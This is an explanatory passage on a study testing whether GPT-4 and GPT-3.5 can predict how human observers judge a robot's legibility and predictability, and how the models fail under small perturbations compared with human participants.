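In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could judge how an observer would see a robot's behaviour. They wrote 20 short situations. In one, a robot has to take a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and steps to the left, and the models had to say whether an observer would find this legible. In others, the models had to say whether a plan was predictable, matched what people expected or hid the robot's goal. The researchers also asked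 100 people the same questions, and GPT-4's answers were close to theirs.

Small changes then made GPT-4 less accurate. In one version, the robot wore a label reading "not a legible agent", but the observer couldn't read it. The label should have made no difference, yet GPT-4 gave fewer correct answers for all four kinds of behaviour. In another version, the observer couldn't see the robot at all, so the right answer was "can't say". GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of the 20 situations.

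Twenty people who watched a real robot did much better. With an unreadable label on the robot, 85% still found its step to the left legible. When the researchers blurred the robot out of the video, 75% answered "can't say" and the rest answered "no". The scoring was strict, because "no" is a defensible answer if nobody can see the robot. The written version was also more confusing than the video, since it described what the robot did and then added that the observer couldn't see the robot. But a version of GPT-4 that could process images also failed on frames from the blurred video, even though it correctly reported that it couldn't see the robot.

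The researchers also found that GPT-4 switched between "yes" and "no" when they asked it the same question ten times. This is weaker evidence, because they had set the randomness of its answers to the maximum.

These results come from older models, so they don't show how current ones perform. Gusmão and colleagues' tests of goal recognition included newer models, but they measured whether a model could find the true goal, not whether it could predict what people would think. A model that stands in for human observers also has to make their mistakes. A model that recognised R5's purpose from the video would be a better observer than many of the people who watched it, but a designer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the robot was easy for people to understand.

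The problem could be worse if the same model both ran the robot and judged how clear its behaviour was. The model might rate a choice as clear because it would have made the same choice, even if that choice puzzled the people watching.
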